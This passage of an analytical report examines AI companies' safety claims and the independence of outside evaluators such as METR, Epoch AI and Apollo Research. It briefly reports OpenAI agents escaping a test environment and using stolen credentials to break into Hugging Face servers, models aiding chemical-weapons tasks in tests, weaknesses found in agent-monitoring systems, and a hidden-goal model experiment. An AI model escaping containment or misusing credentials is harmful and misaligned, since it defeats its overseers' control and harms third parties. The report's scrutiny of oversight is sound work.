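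Anthropic's lobbying is harder to interpret. An Anthropic policy paper proposed legal duties for large developers that put four dangers first: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Lansing cites a *Politico* report that the company was also quietly promoting a bill to let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Such laws would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but they would focus on dangers it already spends heavily on rather than on misleading advice or chatbots that people find hard to stop using. Lansing also says that the company opposed SB 1047, a stricter 2024 California bill, but it asked for changes in July, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

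### Biological weapons as a test case

The companies have made their most detailed and comparable statements about biological misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It later explained that this was a precaution, because after testing the model it "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could.

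Both companies said they could not rule out a danger, which is a weaker claim than saying they had found one and is almost impossible to disprove. The decisions to add safeguards went partly against the companies' interests, because filters that block would-be poisoners also block some honest biologists. But the decisions also suggested to the public that the new models were remarkably capable.

Anthropic's reports have since become more alarming about what its models can do. In February 2026 it reported that two of them had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in certain tests that involved operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). By August it was acting as though its models had crossed the lower of two thresholds, which is for models that could significantly help people create, obtain or deploy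 chemical or biological weapons. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the scarce expertise needed to develop novel weapons. Webull reports that Anthropic thought its models had not reached the higher threshold, and that it rated the risk as low in both cases, with substantial uncertainty about novel weapons.

A more hazardous model can still pose a low risk if safeguards prevent misuse, but the risk estimate then depends on how well those safeguards work. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had not run its filters on its contractors' work, a total of 133 million chats, from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The admission was clearly against its interest. The Next Web considered it the most serious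 thing in the report, and noted that most of the coverage had led with the rating for misaligned models instead.

In September 2026 Anthropic published 154 pages on how people had misused its models. News organisations described the biological cases differently. The Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, wrote that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Ortutay wrote that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to such weapons. Someone who read only the Examiner would think the danger much further advanced than someone who read only Ortutay. Anthropic stressed that its cases "aren't typical misuse", in a passage quoted by WDBO.

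Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, again treated the lower threshold as crossed. In November the company judged that its strongest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in a separate review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His agreement is some evidence that the company's judgment was sound, since he had accused it of playing down other dangers a few weeks earlier. Still, Anthropic designs the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and deciding that one has would probably be expensive for the company.

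### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance.

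AI did not significantly change how many people completed the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the people with AI succeeded (roughly four people), compared with 6.6% of those without it (roughly five). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference.

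The secondary results lean the other way. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A company could truthfully quote the main result to reassure people or the 1.4 estimate to alarm them.

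The trial is good evidence against the claim that models of the time could guide most novices through the work, since about 95% of the AI group failed. But it doesn't show that the precautions of 2025 were a false alarm. Anthropic had made the weaker claim that it couldn't rule out a meaningful benefit to beginners, and the trial's interval, which reaches 2.62, doesn't rule one out either.

The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Developers have released several generations since, and Anthropic, which previously could not rule out that its models could give serious help, now assumes they can. The trial also tested beginners, whereas the Examiner described the people in Anthropic's misuse cases as scientific researchers. Someone who already knows how to grow cells may gain more from a model's advice than a beginner would, or less. Repeating the trial with current models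 would help, but its results came out about six months after it ended, and companies release new models faster than that.

### Why rivals may ignore a true warning

AI companies also have to decide whether to believe one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with a mathematical model of two competing companies. Each company has an early warning system that gives it private evidence about an approaching danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

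The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its existing state even after conditions change. Each company keeps the level of risk at which it would act too high because it fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring joint action.

The second result is that a company can destroy trust in its evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. In an invented example, company B thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is imminent, and will join a safety project if its estimate rises above 50%. Company A shares a strong warning. If B believes that A would do so in 90% of cases where the danger is real and 5% where it is not, Bayes' rule raises B's estimate to 67%, and B joins. If B suspects that A exaggerates whenever it wants its rivals to slow down, and would issue the same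 warning in 30% of harmless cases instead of 5%, the estimate rises only to 25%. B does not join, although A's evidence may be just as good.

According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence on its own. This is a problem for a company far ahead of the others, which may see a danger before anyone else can check it. The paper also assesses whether companies could manipulate current warning systems and offers a simple way to score a warning.

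The model leaves out a great deal, including governments, outside evaluators, employees who speak to the press, and any third company. But its predictions fit the events of autumn 2026 fairly well. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call to slow down, as The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Even with its rivals' public support, Anthropic wouldn't slow down first. Its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), begins with industry-wide recommendations and includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

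### What company research leaves out

If companies prefer to discuss distant catastrophes, their research should reflect that. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation and other sensitive uses.

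Safety accounted for between 15% and 18% of the companies' papers, depending on how the totals are read, and for 12% or 13% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated increasingly on testing models and adjusting their behaviour before release, and only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. Just 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities like false answers and copyright.

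That is the pattern we would expect from the incentives, but the universities' figure was only 6%, and they have no product to protect, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to outsiders' lack of data on how people use AI products. Their study left out system cards, where companies may discuss some of these risks, and its keyword searches miss papers that use other words. The researchers are also advocates, who work for the AI Disclosures Project and recommend giving outside researchers more access to company data.

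In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney and colleagues looked for gaps in research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches and considered how much each company's interests would encourage it to pursue each one. They found three approaches that had few or no papers and that the companies seemed unlikely to take up: deliberately creating misbehaving models to study, examining how several AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. They were too pessimistic about the first, since Anthropic published an experiment in 2025 in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it.

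Neither study can show what the companies learned and didn't publish. The companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, and even their own tools may cover only part of this. Strauss and colleagues found that Clio, the system Anthropic uses to study conversations without exposing users' identities, covered people using the Claude app but not the businesses that build Claude into their own products.

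## AI safety institutes and evaluators: funders, access and independence

The public relies on outsiders, admitted by the AI companies, to learn what the companies' internal records contain. A small group of organisations does this work, and others study the same dangers without inside access. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and check companies' safety claims. Many of their founders and donors think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which gives evaluators a reason to stress the risks. But evaluators also have a reason to avoid offending the companies, because they need access to the models.

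### Who pays

| Body | Main work | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests how much AI agents can do without help, and investigates incidents | Foundations and individual donors |
| Epoch AI | Collects data on AI progress and builds tests of ability | One foundation, plus paid work for companies and governments |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models secretly work against their developers | Grants at first, and now also customers |
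| Center for AI Safety | Researches and campaigns on catastrophic risks | Grants |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for the British government | Taxpayers |

METR reports that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts, which helped launch a nanotechnology watchdog. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

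METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. It now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists dates and amounts for most large grants. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, or 96% of the $50.1 million in grants with a stated amount. Nearly half of that $47.8 million came in one grant in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, but doesn't publish what they pay. It invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains a little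 if investors believe AI will progress quickly.

Open Philanthropy also helped to start Apollo Research under its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" programme (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, because a nonprofit would struggle to meet market demand. Its new product team would start with software for monitoring AI agents. Apollo now has a commercial reason to want people to worry about AI agents, and to keep AI companies happy if they are customers.

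The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy gave it about $10 million in 2022 and 2023. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. When the Center's lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, critics pointed out that the bill's audit requirement could bring customers to Gray Swan, and Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024.

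The UK AI Security Institute doesn't need donors, but it belongs to a government department that also promotes the British AI industry. Ministers could want it to reassure the public, much as American officials wanted to reassure people about nanotechnology.

### Donors who already think the risk is large

AI evaluators, like other institutes that study risk, depend on donors who share their worries. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, introduces its work on AI by calling the risks "no longer hypothetical".

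Having many donors protects an institute from the whims of any one of them, but not from the influence of a belief they all share. METR is better protected than Epoch against pressure from a single donor, and some of its donors, such as Pew, also fund many other causes. But none of its income comes from people who would welcome a finding that AI is harmless, except perhaps governments that want economic growth.

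Some of these donors also have a stake in the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

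The comparison with oil shows how the arrangement looks, but not that the money has changed any finding. It also overlooks a difference in what the donors want. An oil company that funds pollution research usually hopes for reassurance, while Tallinn and Moskovitz have spent large sums spreading concern about AI. Their shares in Anthropic would give them a reason to want reassurance too, although Bak-Coleman notes that some of the billionaires are said to have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles.

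### Access on the companies' terms

For several years evaluators had little access to models that they could lose. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, and METR said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access. A 2024 post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, argued that people wrongly assumed METR had ongoing access to models before release.

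METR has since investigated incidents, reviewed companies' risk reports and searched for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. It found new vulnerabilities at both companies, which would have been very hard to do without inside access.

METR's largest project of this kind measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from METR worked on it at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3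 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report discloses that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had redacted evidence, describe what kind it was, and publish its main conclusions.

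Confidential data don't have to ruin an audit. The team that reanalysed the six-city pollution study could publish its calculations without releasing the health records. But because Anthropic's evidence is redacted, nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat METR's work. The estimate that progress has doubled also suits both organisations, since it supports METR's case for vigilance and came out days after Anthropic filed to sell shares.

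METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence of independence. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The low risk rating went against what METR's donors might expect, and the finding about the threshold was unwelcome to Anthropic, which had given METR access.

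The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans the threshold, so there is room to disagree about whether it has been met. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

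Some critics think METR can't be independent under these conditions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard for accountants, and objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. The last objection is the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff had no social ties to Anthropic's employees.

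### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, tried to deal with these problems in its AEF-1 standard, published in December 2025. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Evaluators should have the same access as a highly privileged employee and be free to publish with only limited redactions. Intellectual property is a permitted reason for redaction, and it probably covers much of what Anthropic removed.

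Many of the people who signed the letter run organisations that would do the evaluating, so they would benefit if companies followed its advice. But the conditions would also cost some of them business. Apollo, for example, could not sell much software to a company it was evaluating from within.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist covers whether staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. Medical and scientific journals commonly ask about the previous few years, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* sets the period at 48 months.

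Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and Bak-Coleman could find out about the talks because METR disclosed them elsewhere in its report. A less scrupulous evaluator could fill in the same form and disclose nothing. Bak-Coleman also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and that OpenAI then chose Goodfire to assess it. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake but would not bar the arrangement.

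### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI faced the same difficulty with FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days, which it released in November 2024. The problems were unpublished, so their answers could not have been in a model's training data. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%.

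OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch first acknowledged this in its paper on the day OpenAI announced o3. The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out the delay and reported that some of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know who was paying. It also emerged that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 and had downloaded the problems only after finalizing its training data.

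Epoch could not prove this, but it withheld the solutions to 50 problems to make cheating easier to detect. A model that did well on the other problems and badly on those would arouse suspicion. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. That result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the company had tested a different version with more computing power and on a smaller set of problems.

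Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It lists OpenAI as a client for FrontierMath work, including a 2026 audit of the data. Coefficient Giving contributed $70,000 in March 2025 to improve the benchmark. The late disclosure did more damage than OpenAI's funding, because readers judged the o3 score in December 2024 without knowing that OpenAI had seen the questions.

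### Results that went against expectations

METR has published findings that weaken its own case. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*.

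METR warns about AI speeding up AI research, so it had reason to expect, and perhaps to hope, that its trial would show AI tools making developers faster. The trial instead found that the tools slowed developers down, and that developers misjudged their own speed. METR published the result prominently and later cited it as a reason to doubt Anthropic's staff survey, which relied on people's estimates of their own speed. It also cautioned that the trial covered only one setting and early-2025 tools.

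The effect did not last. When METR reported on a follow-up in February 2026, programmers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though chance could explain either figure. METR thought the trial probably understated the benefit, because some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. This explanation suits METR's outlook, but it is plausible, because a trial can't measure how much AI helps with work that people refuse to do without it.

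METR has continued to publish unexciting results. Its best-known chart plots the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two weeks earlier METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. The findings are compatible because that estimate covered well-specified tasks.

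### Scoring "AI 2027"

Forecasts also let outsiders check groups that warn about AI. The best-known is "AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and possibly kills everyone a few years later. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of Apollo Research, so he belongs to the same small network.

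The title of AI 2027 made its forecast look firmer than it was. AI 2027 explains in a note that 2027 was the year its writers thought most likely when they began, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A reader who saw only the title could easily have mistaken one possibility for the expected date, as readers mistook the high-emissions climate scenario for the expected outcome.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. On measurable quantities, progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, at which changes forecast to take a year would take about 18 months. The group had already moved its estimates for full automation of coding several years later, and in the spring of 2026 it moved them earlier again. The mediocre grade is more credible because publishing it went against the group's interest, although the group also chose what to grade and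 how.

Then the evidence moved back towards the original scenario. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) put METR's estimate of doubled progress several months ahead of the "AI 2027" timeline. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems.) The comparison is loose because the scenario tracked the speed of research on algorithms, while METR mainly measured benchmark scores. Early assessments of a fast-moving forecast evidently depend a good deal on the month in which they are made.

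### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also rely on its staff to tell them where to look. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

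On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

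The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reported that the three also feared former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

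Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published the messages in question and both have a lot to lose. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively. OpenAI has not cut METR off, and the two signed a new agreement in November. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which messages to METR broke the rule have a reason to send fewer of them. Two weeks earlier, the Forum's letter had asked companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, but its conditions don't cover the employees who talk to them.

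### Who chooses the auditor

Governments have begun to expect outside checks on AI companies. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

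Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to have independent evaluators test models that could pose serious large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require an audit.

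| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | What the auditor sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, plus free tokens from Anthropic | Staff, internal tools and unpublished data | METR's conclusions, and the evidence Anthropic does not redact |
| White House Accord | The company | Presumably the company | Probably whatever the contract allows | Probably whatever the contract allows |
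| EU code of practice | The company | Normally the company | Enough of the model to test it for serious risks | A summary, if publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks |
| Evaluation by the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The AI Office | The model, including its source code if necessary | Whatever the office releases, within confidentiality rules |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses an evaluator | Normally the company | Whatever the company allows | How far outside evaluators took part |

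OpenAI's first agreements suggest what the Accord may produce. On 16 November the company signed up four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and presented this as honouring the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the agreements fell short of the promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

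In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more accurate after researchers stopped the factories from choosing and paying them. Under the Accord, the EU code and SB 53, AI companies still choose their evaluators. METR avoids the payment problem by refusing company money, but Anthropic still decided which evaluators to admit.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to the Gujarat system. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and a company that refuses access risks a fine. However, the office needs specialists, and it already pays METR for technical help with judging whether people could lose control of AI. If companies and regulators rely on the same few evaluators, even a regulator that can choose freely will have few options.
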